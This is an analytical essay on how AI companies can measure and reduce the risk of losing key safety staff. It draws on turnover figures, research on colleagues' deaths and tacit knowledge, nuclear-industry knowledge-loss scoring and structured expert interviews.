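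A newer analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company, covers 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at 10 companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

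These ratios are easy to misread because a company that is hiring fast will have a good one even if many people leave. Zeki's growth figures can help correct for this. Dividing a company's yearly growth rate by one less than its ratio gives departures as a share of staff at the start of the year, which is about 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. This is only a rough check because it combines average growth since 2022 with ratios from 2025, but the results are not far from SignalFire's figures.

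The assumed 25% is therefore high for these companies as a whole. At OpenAI's 18%, a function with three holders has a 10.5% chance of losing them all in a year, rather than 11.4%. Nearly all of that risk still comes from the common-cause loss. The correction matters more for a function held by one person, which would be uncovered about 21% of the time at OpenAI's rate and 14% at Anthropic's if replacement still took 18 months.

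A company's average turnover may also be a poor guide to turnover on its safety team. OpenAI had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff by August 2024, by Kokotajlo's count. That autumn, Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* compared the staff's open letter from the board crisis with public employment records. As its headline suggests, a company can keep most of its employees while losing many of its leaders.

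A turnover rate can also leave out transfers within a company. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 authors on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left DeepMind. That is about 11% a year, close to the company's general rate. But Nolan also cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects within a year. Those transfers could have mattered more than the departures to anyone who relied on the team.

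### When one resignation prompts others

The odds for independent exits hold only if one person's resignation has no effect on anyone else's. That is doubtful in AI, where people who have worked together often leave together. Nolan reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and that two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. In August four senior Google researchers left to start a company. Zeki's founder told Nolan that more people than usual were founding companies and "bringing some of their friends with them."

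Startups have the same problem. According to Fortune (2026), a group of senior staff left Thinking Machines, the company Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, and within days at least two more researchers were reported to be leaving.

These cases can't show how much of the clustering is contagion, where one exit causes another. Friends may leave at the same time because they dislike the same new strategy or because a rival has made them all offers. *The turnover contagion process*, a review of the research, finds abundant evidence that turnover leads to more turnover, and suggests that people copy colleagues they see withdrawing from their work.

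*Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (AlKetbi, Yam and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best source for how much more likely people are to leave after their colleagues do. It follows 121,883 people in Hong Kong's official register of finance professionals between 2007 and 2024. When more than 30% of a person's colleagues had left within six months, that person was 23% more likely than usual to leave.

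This is a correlation, and AlKetbi and colleagues treated everyone at the same firm as connected, so departures from a failing bank would look contagious even if its employees had never met. Even if the correlation is causal, the effect would raise a 25% yearly chance of leaving only to about 31%. If all three holders of a function had the higher rate for the whole year, the chance of losing all three would rise from 1.6% to 2.9%, far less than the 11.4% that comes from adding a common-cause loss.

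A finance firm's whole staff, however, may be a poor model for five researchers who joined to work with one person. Losing that leader could be more like a common-cause loss, where one event leads several people to leave. A manager can allow for this by asking which holders would probably leave together, such as former classmates or people from the same startup. Three holders who would all follow the same person out protect a function little better than one, so the manager can count them as one when estimating the odds.

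### Overload before anyone resigns

Burnout is long-lasting stress at work that leaves people exhausted, cynical about the job and less effective at it. It raises the odds of a gap because the team loses capacity before the person leaves. Suppose a team's only transcript reader works badly for the last six months of a four-year stay, and replacing her takes 18 months. The function is then uncovered or poorly covered for two years out of every five and a half, or 36% of the time, compared with 27% if she had worked well until she left.

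There is little evidence on how overload affects people who supervise AI. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies about "brain fry," a mental exhaustion that comes from using or supervising AI tools more than a person can cope with. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it, and that people who used several tools or supervised several AI agents were most at risk. The researchers distinguish brain fry from burnout, which is chronic.

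Workers with brain fry reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones than those without it, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business*. They were also more likely to want to quit (34% against 25%), according to *AI Brain Fry*, which draws on an interview with one of the researchers.

These results bear on safety work because reading transcripts and checking AI-written research both involve supervising AI. But a one-time survey cannot show that the fatigue caused the errors, since people who are already struggling may both lean on AI more and make more mistakes. BCG, the consultancy that ran the study, also advises companies on adopting AI. Most respondents had jobs quite different from safety work, and ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers. A manager would most want to know whether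 overworked safety staff miss more problems, but there seems to be no published study of this.

Some evidence suggests that AI safety workers are under strain. In survey figures Spencer Greenberg discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, 59% of people working on AI safety reported burnout and 68% had trouble switching off from work. About half said such problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were still functioning but found it hard to rest or stay motivated.

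People who are struggling may be more willing to answer such a survey, and those who consider leaving may not resign. Fear of catastrophe may also be only part of the cause, since young academics report similar troubles and, like them, many people in AI safety rely on a series of short fellowships or grants. In the wider tech industry, Lenny's Newsletter (2026) found that burnout among the workers it surveys had risen by 11 points in a year.

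Some people respond to strain by moving to a narrower job. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in summer 2026, explaining that the demands of a co-founder's job had harmed her health and that she would prefer a role with a tighter focus. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report from days later that she was rejoining OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. A team that noticed the strain early might have been able to offer a narrower job itself.

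A manager can't measure exhaustion directly, but can count some of its likely signs:

- how many transcripts each reader gets through in a week, and how many minutes each one takes
- how many releases each reviewer handled this quarter compared with last, since Mark Chen has said that OpenAI's release cycles have become much shorter
- how many reviews the team shortened or skipped to meet a launch date
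- how many objections each reviewer raised, especially if the number has dropped to zero
- how many days off the only holder of a function has taken this year
- how many requests for staff, access or computing power executives have refused or left unanswered

Nobody has established what level of any of these measures predicts a resignation or a missed problem, so it makes sense to compare people with their own earlier figures. A reader may raise fewer objections because she is missing problems or because the models have improved. To find out, the manager can add old transcripts with known problems to the pile and count how many she catches. If she used to find nine out of ten and now finds six, she is missing four times as many as before. Readers should know that the manager does this from time to time, or the test will damage trust more than it helps.

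## What the loss of a key person costs

The harm of losing a key person is harder to estimate than the odds that they will leave. Comparing a team before and after a resignation can mislead, because people often resign from teams that are already in trouble. Superalignment, for example, was already short of computing power when Leike resigned, so nobody can tell how much of the later damage came from losing him.

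Economists measure the effect of losing a colleague by studying sudden deaths, which usually have nothing to do with how well the person's colleagues were working. If those colleagues then do worse than similar people who lost nobody, the death is probably the reason. Nobody seems to have done such a study of AI safety teams, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of biologists, inventors and open-source programmers.

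### Coauthors of star scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, all aged 67 or younger and still doing research. These scientists had 47 coauthors each on average, 5,267 in total. The researchers matched nearly all the coauthors with similar scientists who had worked with an eminent scientist who had not died. They counted each person's papers per year, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles attract more citations.

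After a star's death, the coauthors' weighted output fell by about 8%. Excluding papers written with the star, it still fell by about 5%, so the loss of joint papers explains only part of the decline. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it was delayed because the coauthors could work for a while from the star's last ideas, and on grants that typically run for three to five years.

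Most of these coauthors were not close colleagues of the star. On average they had last published together nine years before the death, and only about 12% worked at the same institution. Coauthors at the same institution lost no more output than the others. Working on the same subject seems to have mattered more. Coauthors in the top quarter for overlap with the star's topics lost about 17% of their output, compared with about 6% for the rest, though this difference is only borderline significant. Coauthors of stars who sat on government funding panels did not lose more than others, which suggests that most coauthors had lost a source of ideas rather than a patron.

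If safety research works in a similar way, a departure could harm a team's work for years, and a manager who sees no drop in the first year has little evidence that the team will avoid one later.

### The helper with few papers

*Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) examines whether the effect of losing a star scientist depends on what kind of star they were. The study covers 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008. Oettl classed them as productive if they had ever reached the top 5% of their field in a single year's citations and weighted publications. He used software to read the acknowledgments in about 50,000 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*, and classed scientists as helpful if they had ever been among the 20% whom authors thanked most in a year.

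| Type of scientist | Number who died | Average papers published | Change in coauthors' weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful | 35 | 83 | −16% |
| Helpful only | 28 | 28 | −14% |
| Productive only | 17 | 59 | no clear change |
| Neither | 69 | 23 | used as the baseline |

The changes are measured without counting papers written with the person who died. Losing scientists who were only helpful did more damage than losing those who were only productive, even though the helpful scientists had published less than half as many papers.

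Coauthors who lost a helpful scientist went on publishing about as many papers as the baseline group, but the papers appeared in less-cited journals and drew 22% to 27% fewer citations. Coauthors' weighted output fell by about an extra 15% when the person they lost was known for criticism and advice, and by about an extra 10% when that person had supplied materials such as antibodies. Losing someone who gave technical assistance made no clear difference, perhaps because others could do the same work.

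When Oettl compared the productive-only group with its own matched controls, coauthors' output rose by about 12% after the death. That result may not hold up, because it is based on only 17 deaths. Authors also sometimes thank people because they are powerful, so acknowledgments are an imperfect measure of help. Even so, Oettl's study is probably the most relevant of the death studies for a safety team, where a reviewer's main contribution is often to tell colleagues that their result is wrong.

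### Inventors who had learned to work together

*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) studied more ordinary inventors. It used American tax and patent records to find 4,714 who had died at 60 or younger, with an average of only 2.5 patent applications each. It compared their 14,150 surviving co-inventors with a similar number of people whose co-inventors had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning about 4% less and producing 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have been.

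The two inventors would have produced most of the lost patents together. The loss was greater when they had collaborated closely. Jaravel and colleagues also examined the dead inventors' other coworkers and ruled out disruption of the firm as the main explanation.

The study found that a partnership grew more valuable as the two people worked together. This suggests that partners are hard to replace because they have learned how to collaborate with each other. If they had simply been a good match, the partnership would have been equally valuable from the start. A safety team that loses one member of a practiced pair therefore can't restore what it had just by hiring someone equally skilled.

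This differs from the result for star scientists, whose closest coauthors did not lose significantly more than their other coauthors. Both findings could be right, since a star's ideas can help people who rarely see the star, while an ordinary partner's value may lie mostly in the work the two do together.

### Fields that grew after losing a star

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The study covered 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked. It compared what happened in those subfields after the deaths with what happened in about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

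After star scientists died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the stars' subfields. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%, which made up for the whole decline within five years. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on different earlier research.

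The stars do not seem to have blocked outsiders on purpose. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on a government funding panel, and only three edited a journal. But most of the new entry followed the deaths of the most accomplished stars, so outsiders may have decided that competing with them was not worth the trouble. Entry also looked weaker in subfields where the remaining researchers formed a tight group or held influential positions, although many of those differences are too uncertain to rely on.

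Two other results suggest that losing an eminent colleague may do less harm than people assume. Oettl cites work by Fabian Waldinger, who found no effect on the output of scientists who stayed in German departments after the Nazi government dismissed their colleagues. In *Why Stars Matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl found that hiring a star did not raise the overall output of a university department's existing members.

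However, that second average combines gains for colleagues who worked on related subjects with losses for those who worked on unrelated ones. Hiring a star helped the department mainly by attracting better people afterward. If losing a star likewise makes it harder to attract good people, a safety team could keep working normally after losing its lead and notice the damage only when strong candidates stop applying.

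### Software projects that lost every main developer

Open-source software shows more directly what happens when nobody is left to do a job. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) used the truck factor to identify the main developers of 1,932 popular projects. In 315 projects (16%), all the main developers had left. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because at least one new main developer took over. One new developer was enough in 86% of the surviving projects. Nearly two-thirds of the takeovers happened within a year, and few happened after the second year.

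Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers who had taken over software projects after the main developers left, and received 33 replies. About half of the respondents had stepped in because they used the software themselves. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by lack of permission to change the project's main copy. In some cases, the people who could have granted permission had already left. In just over half of the surviving projects, all the new main developers had contributed before the old ones left.

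*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including many smaller ones. About 90% of the projects had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered, so about 65% of all the projects lost their main developers and never found a new one. These figures suggest that losing core developers is a critical problem. The paper's full title implies the opposite, but the researchers never argue for that.

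The two studies define abandonment somewhat differently, which may explain part of the gap between 16% and 90%. Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone only if other people kept changing the project for at least a year afterward, so a project that stopped would not be among their 315. Popular projects also have more users who might help out before the last main developer leaves.

Nourry and colleagues could have made a reasonable argument for the word "myth". If nearly every project loses its main developers and open-source software still thrives, such losses can't be very dangerous to open source as a whole, because users can move to another program. But this doesn't help the people who depend on a project that nobody rescues.

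Neither 41% nor 27% is a reliable estimate of a safety team's chance of rescue, because Avelino and colleagues warn against applying their results to closed-source projects, and a safety team can't draw on volunteers. The obstacles to rescue are more likely to apply to a safety team. A colleague who steps in will also need time and permission, and the person who could have given permission may be the one who left.

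Survival is also a poor measure of quality. OpenSSL, encryption software used by two-thirds of web servers, had a single maintainer until 2014, when the Heartbleed bug, which affected millions of sites, was discovered. A survey of abandoned projects would have counted OpenSSL as alive until then, because its maintainer was still working on it.

### A small average and a complete gap

These findings conflict less than they seem to. If A left the invented team of five in the coverage table and the other four each lost 8% of their output, the team would lose about a third of one person's work in addition to A's own. A part-time hire might make up for that third, but the two functions that only A could perform would stop completely.

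Many of the scientists in the death studies had their own laboratories and grants, and could finish a paper without the star. Their average loss of 5% to 8% is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a team loses the only person who performs a function. It is a better guide to the smaller, slower losses among colleagues whose own functions continue.

Simple arithmetic also helps explain how a field can grow while the people closest to the star decline. Collaborators wrote about 11% of the papers in the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied in 2019, and other scientists wrote the remaining 89%:

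change in the subfield's output = 0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% = +5.4%

This is close to the direct estimate of 5.2%, which is too imprecise to rule out no change. If the same two rates held everywhere, a subfield would shrink once collaborators wrote more than about 29% of its papers, and in a small safety team everyone is a collaborator.

Missed errors are the hardest cost to compare. These studies all measure output such as papers, patents or code, but a safety reviewer's best work may be preventing a dangerous release. A team could lose its best critic and publish just as many evaluations the following year. Oettl comes closest to detecting this kind of loss, finding that the quality of coauthors' papers fell but their number did not.

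Citations only partly measure how well a team catches errors, though, since other researchers may cite a flawed evaluation for years before anyone finds the flaw. The 14% to 16% drop therefore doesn't estimate how many more hazards a safety team would miss. The true figure could be much higher, and nobody keeps a list of overlooked hazards.

### When the person is still alive

A researcher who resigns can continue safety work elsewhere, so the field loses less than it would from a death. The employer gets little of this benefit, and it may lose more than one person. Baghai, Silva and Ye's *Teams and Bankruptcy* studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt. Afterward, those who had depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents. But inventors who had worked together often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. If safety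 researchers behave similarly, a group that follows its lead to a rival may do well there, while the old employer loses their skills and the habits they had built as a team.

Oettl reports that Boris Groysberg and colleagues found that star financial analysts became less productive after changing firms, because much of their success had depended on the firm they left. When someone leaves a safety team alone for another employer, the new employer may therefore not gain everything the team loses.

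Unlike sudden deaths, resignations usually come with some notice, and a team that uses it well might lose less than the death studies suggest. But a resignation can be a sign of a dispute over resources or priorities, which may go on harming the team after the person leaves. The death studies are designed to exclude that kind of harm.

The argument that departures can renew a field also partly applies to safety teams. Suppose a team's lead is known for testing whether models could help build biological weapons, and has a low opinion of research on deception. Her younger colleagues may never propose a test for deception, even if she would have listened to them. Her successor might add one in the first month. Her departure would then improve the team's oversight capacity, provided somebody else could still run the biological tests.

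A biologist can enter a new field by publishing a paper, but a safety team gets newcomers only if the company hires them. Whether the team gains new ideas after its lead leaves therefore depends on whether the company keeps the post and is willing to fill it with someone who thinks differently. A company that abolishes the post loses the lead without gaining a newcomer's ideas. The same may happen if it gives the work to the lead's closest allies, since there are signs that tight groups keep newcomers out.

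A manager can get some of this benefit without waiting for a resignation. She can privately ask each member which test they would run if the choice were theirs alone, then give one of those tests some time and computing power. If several people name the same neglected risk, the team has probably been deferring to someone.

### Ranking people by the cost of losing them

A ranking by publications would put the productive-only immunologists well above the helpful-only ones, which is the wrong order if the aim is to protect everyone else's work. It makes more sense to rank people by what would stop or get worse without them:

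1. Make sure the coverage table includes second opinions. Besides asking people whom they consult, check whose comments on drafts led to changes in the past six months.
2. For each person, list the functions that have no other holder.
3. Score the harm that a month without each function would do, from 1 to 10, and multiply it by the number of months needed to get the function working again.
4. Add up each person's scores. Use the amount of help they give colleagues to separate people with similar totals, and their own output only after that.

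As a formula:

cost of losing a person = sum of (monthly harm × months uncovered)

Suppose the manager of the invented team finds that D, who shares the writing of risk reports with two others, is also the person everyone asks about odd results. With made-up scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Person | Functions that would stop | Monthly harm × months uncovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
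| D | Second opinions | 5 × 18 | 90 |
| A | Reading transcripts; power to halt a release | (6 × 9) + (10 × 1) | 64 |
| C | Interpretability audits | 4 × 12 | 48 |
| B | None | none | 0 |

D ranks first, even though D may be named on very few papers and looked easy to replace in the original coverage table. B's score of zero means only that no function would stop immediately if B left. A would then be the only person able to check AI-written research, so the manager should redo the ranking after every departure.

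The scores are guesses, and changing the assumptions behind them can change the order. If somebody could learn to do D's job in nine months, D's score would fall to 45 and D would drop to third place. A's score depends even more on the assumption that, within a month, an executive would give somebody else the power to halt a release. If the company left that power unassigned for a year, A's score would rise from 64 to 174, nearly twice D's current score.

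## Recording what a key person knows, and what recording misses

In the invented team of five, losing D would do half as much damage if someone could learn to give second opinions in nine months instead of 18. Writing down what D knows before D leaves could speed up that learning, but documents capture some kinds of knowledge well and others hardly at all. A manager who can't tell these kinds apart may spend weeks on documents that won't help anyone.

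### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." For example, most people can recognize a friend's face, but few could write instructions that would let a stranger pick that friend out of a crowd.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a more cautious definition from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly." An interview may capture what D has simply never explained, but the team needs some other way to pass on what D can't explain.

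Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, divided the subject further in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*:

- Relational tacit knowledge could go into words but hasn't. The person who has it may be keeping it secret, may think it too obvious to mention, or may not realize that anyone lacks it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is skill that lies in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. A physicist can write down the equations, but nobody learns to ride by reading them.
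- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by taking part. Knowing when a driver may politely bend a traffic rule is an example, and the answer differs from city to city.

Taber (2013), who reviewed the book, reports that Collins sees individuals as parasites that feed on the knowledge their society holds. If that is right, a person who leaves the group gradually loses touch with this knowledge, and a group that breaks up may lose it altogether.

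### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

Collins began by studying the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. When a Canadian defense laboratory announced it early in 1970, nobody else had got a gas laser to work at much more than half that pressure. The TEA laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

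For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he interviewed had built one from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had the technique, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

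Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." Other physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask learned little.

But secrecy doesn't explain the trouble with the electrodes. One laboratory passed on equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a second laboratory found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

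In other cases the builders could not pass on the important facts because they did not know them. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory realized, thanks only to earlier experience, that another group's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. One builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked.

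Collins later added that nobody managed to build the laser with the help of a go-between who had not built one. A manager who takes notes from a departing expert and briefs the successor three months later is such a go-between.

Seven laboratories is a small sample, and they were rivals, whereas members of one safety team have less reason to hide things from each other. Collins also accepted that someone might build a working laser from published sources alone. A later article on the laser gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the American laboratory that tried to follow it first phoned the authors to check the measurements.

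Collins found a similar problem decades later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he examined why other physicists had needed years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, and attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. He suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would make results easier to repeat. A safety team could note with each test how many attempts it took to get it working, so that a successor knows how much trouble to expect.

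### Forgetting how to make a weapon

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the argument to whole countries. Using the historical record and designers' recollections, they argued that if weapons design stopped and the designers had no new generation to teach, nuclear weapons would, in an important though qualified sense, "have been uninvented." A later government could still build them, but much of the work would be like inventing them again.

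The first atomic bomb designers badly underestimated the job, according to an article in The Independent. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected to be hard.

The argument relies partly on the memories of weapons designers, who had reason to think their own experience was irreplaceable. A country starting again would also know that the bomb works, which the first designers did not. The American weapons program later provided a smaller but better-documented case when it had to restart production of a single material.

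That material, code-named Fogbank, is part of some American warheads, and its composition is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone with expertise in making it had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled the plant that produced it.

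NNSA knew this in 2000 and listed Fogbank among the program's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to relearn the process, to practice in a small surviving pilot plant, and to consider an easier substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, practice at the pilot plant stopped for a time when the money was used elsewhere, and NNSA did not pursue the substitute until 2007. In March 2007 it discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, so the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

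The trouble cost NNSA $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes an official Los Alamos journal that describes one cause of the problem. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank came out purer than the original. The warhead depended on the original level of impurity, so NNSA had to change the process to make the material less pure. If the original workers never knew that the impurity mattered, even perfect exit interviews would not have revealed this.

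NNSA rejected GAO's explanation in an August 2009 statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe and attributed the trouble to rebuilding a complex production line from scratch, but conceded that the retirements had made this harder. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because if NNSA still had the recipe and needed years to make it work, then the recipe left out much of what the old staff had known.

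GAO also blamed management for much of the program's one-year delay, because the new plant started almost exactly a year late. The W76 program manager complained after the plant missed its planned opening in March 2005, but had no authority over its construction. The $69 million therefore overstates what the lost knowledge cost, because some of the money paid for relearning that began too late.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) no longer relies on records alone to pass on weapons knowledge. Its magazine describes new ways of teaching that knowledge alongside work to preserve it.

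### What safety researchers know and haven't written down

Nobody seems to have sorted AI safety work into Collins's categories, so any division is partly guesswork. The reasons behind a test are probably mostly relational, in that the tester could explain them in a sentence but nobody has asked. For example, she may have dropped a question because two experts disagreed about the answer, or limited the model to five attempts because the team was short of computing power that week.

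A key person can often also write down which results not to trust. Burns and colleagues, for example, warned that their weak-to-strong experiment might make their method look better than it is. Someone who takes over that research can read the warning and check new results for the same flaw.

Many such warnings never appear in a paper. Daniel Kokotajlo's account of a chilling effect on publishing at OpenAI suggests that researchers, like Collins's physicists, sometimes keep quiet because they would lose something by speaking.

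Bodily skill matters less to people who work at keyboards, but a virologist's sense that a recipe would fail in a real laboratory comes partly from having done such work by hand. Knowing which odd transcripts deserve a second look is harder to record. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts may stop at one before she can say why, much as people recognize a face. She can list some of the signs afterward, and the list will help a newcomer. But the newcomer will still be slower and will miss cases that don't fit the list, and only practice beside an experienced reader is likely to close that gap.

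Collective knowledge includes how much evidence the team wants before raising a concern with an executive, and which well-known test everyone has quietly stopped trusting. This knowledge shifts as the models change, so a written version starts to go out of date immediately. It also depends on people working together, so a reorganization can destroy it even if nobody resigns. OpenAI may have lost some of this knowledge when it divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams by subject, though outsiders can't tell.

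### Scoring each post

Interviews take time, so a manager needs to know where to begin. Nuclear power companies have faced this problem for decades as their engineers retire. In a 2017 guide, the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, gives managers two scores for each employee. The attrition factor reflects how soon the person is likely to go, and the position factor reflects how hard the person's knowledge would be to replace:

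| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; needs 3–5 years of training and experience; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical; some documents or some overlap with people at other sites; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important; documented or known to colleagues; 1–2 years |
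| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by clear, current procedures; less than a year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; the company can easily hire people who have it |

The manager then multiplies the two:

total risk = attrition factor × position factor

If the total is 20 or more, the manager should act immediately, including by making a plan to retain the person's knowledge. At 16 to 19, the manager should plan how and when to replace the person, and at 10 to 15 should look ahead to how the work will get done. Below 10, the manager need only note the post's duties and decide whether it will need filling.

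*Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment* (Kosilov, 2011) gives almost the same scales in a course that uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American public power company, as its example. An attrition factor of 5 on its scale means retirement within two years. Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, also scores position and attrition in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

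Kosilov compares two specialists at the Tennessee Valley Authority. One is the only person who can work out why a wire or cable failed. The other is an expert on vibration and structural strength who represents the company on outside panels but shares most of that expertise with two colleagues. On the IAEA's scale, the cable specialist would probably get a position factor of 4 or 5 and the structural expert only a 3. The IAEA warns that managers tend to give people a high position factor just for being good at their jobs, and recommends that the management team review the scores together.

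The attrition factor needs adapting for safety teams because a nuclear engineer's retirement date is often known years ahead, while a safety researcher may resign at short notice. One option is to base the factor on the year by which the person is more likely than not to have left. At the 25% yearly chance of leaving assumed earlier, 56% of people are still there after two years and 42% after three, so that year is the third and the factor is 4. At OpenAI's estimated 18%, it is the fourth year and the factor is 3. At Anthropic's 11%, it is the sixth year and the factor is 1.

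D's position factor is harder to settle, because the IAEA's criteria point in different directions. D's knowledge is unique and undocumented, which suggests a 5, but a successor could learn the job in 18 months, which suggests a 3. Nuclear plants run for decades, while an AI company may release four or five major models in 18 months, so 5 seems the better choice. D's total then depends on turnover:

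| Yearly chance that D leaves | Attrition factor | Position factor | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 18% | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 11% | 1 | 5 | 5 |

D goes from needing immediate action to the lowest band, although losing D tomorrow would harm the team just as much. The IAEA partly corrects for this by recommending a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their total score. That rule may be all a manager needs in a team of five. Multiplying the factors matters more in a department of 200, where nobody can interview everyone at once.

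Case studies from companies that adopted the method support it, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison with similar plants that didn't adopt it. The method takes a small team only an hour or two, though, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

### Interviewing people about real decisions

The Tennessee Valley Authority interviews people in high-scoring posts with a questionnaire. It begins with broad questions, such as what they would tell a replacement if they had only one day left. Later questions cover pattern recognition, including which sounds or readings might look like a problem but are routine, and which signs of a coming breakdown an inexperienced person would miss. An interviewer could put these last two questions to a transcript reader almost unchanged.

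The interviewer first collects a list of topics and notes for each one whether anyone else knows it, whether it is written down, and how long it takes to learn. The interviewer then asks for details on only the topics that matter most.

Even experts who are willing to share what they know leave much of it out. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared ways of getting surgeons to describe a complex operation. When the surgeons described it from memory, they unintentionally left out almost 70% of what a novice would need to know. With years of practice, the steps of a skill run together and become automatic, which makes them hard to notice.

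Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering these missing steps and the decisions behind them. Militello (2026) looks back on more than 30 years of developing these methods for people who make difficult decisions in real settings. Clark and colleagues found that such interviews brought out more of the surgeons' actions and decisions than free description did. In another study, though, surgeons described only 66% of a procedure's 46 steps even with prompting, up from 44% without it.

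The missing share could be larger or smaller for safety work. Researchers can count the steps in an operation, but nobody has a complete list of what a good reviewer notices.

One common form of the interview goes back over a single real case several times. Adapted for a safety team, it might go like this:

1. Choose a recent case in which the person changed the team's mind, or nearly got it wrong.
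2. Ask for the story from start to finish, and put together a timeline from the transcripts and messages of the day.
3. Go back to each decision. Ask what the person noticed, what they had expected to see, what else they considered, and what a newcomer would probably have done.
4. Change the details. Ask what they would have decided if the score had been lower, or if the launch had been a month away.
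5. Give the notes and a similar old case to a colleague who wasn't involved. Wherever the colleague goes wrong, the interviewer has found the next question to ask.

Suppose a model refused all 40 dangerous requests in a test, and D rejected this reassuring result. When asked how D knew to reject it, D says, "I check whether the refusals look right." That is true but too vague to help a successor much. Going back over the case, D remembers that every refusal had the same wording and arrived faster than the model's normal answers. D had guessed that a separate filter was blocking the requests before they reached the model, which would mean the test had measured the filter. A successor can learn in a minute to check for both signs.

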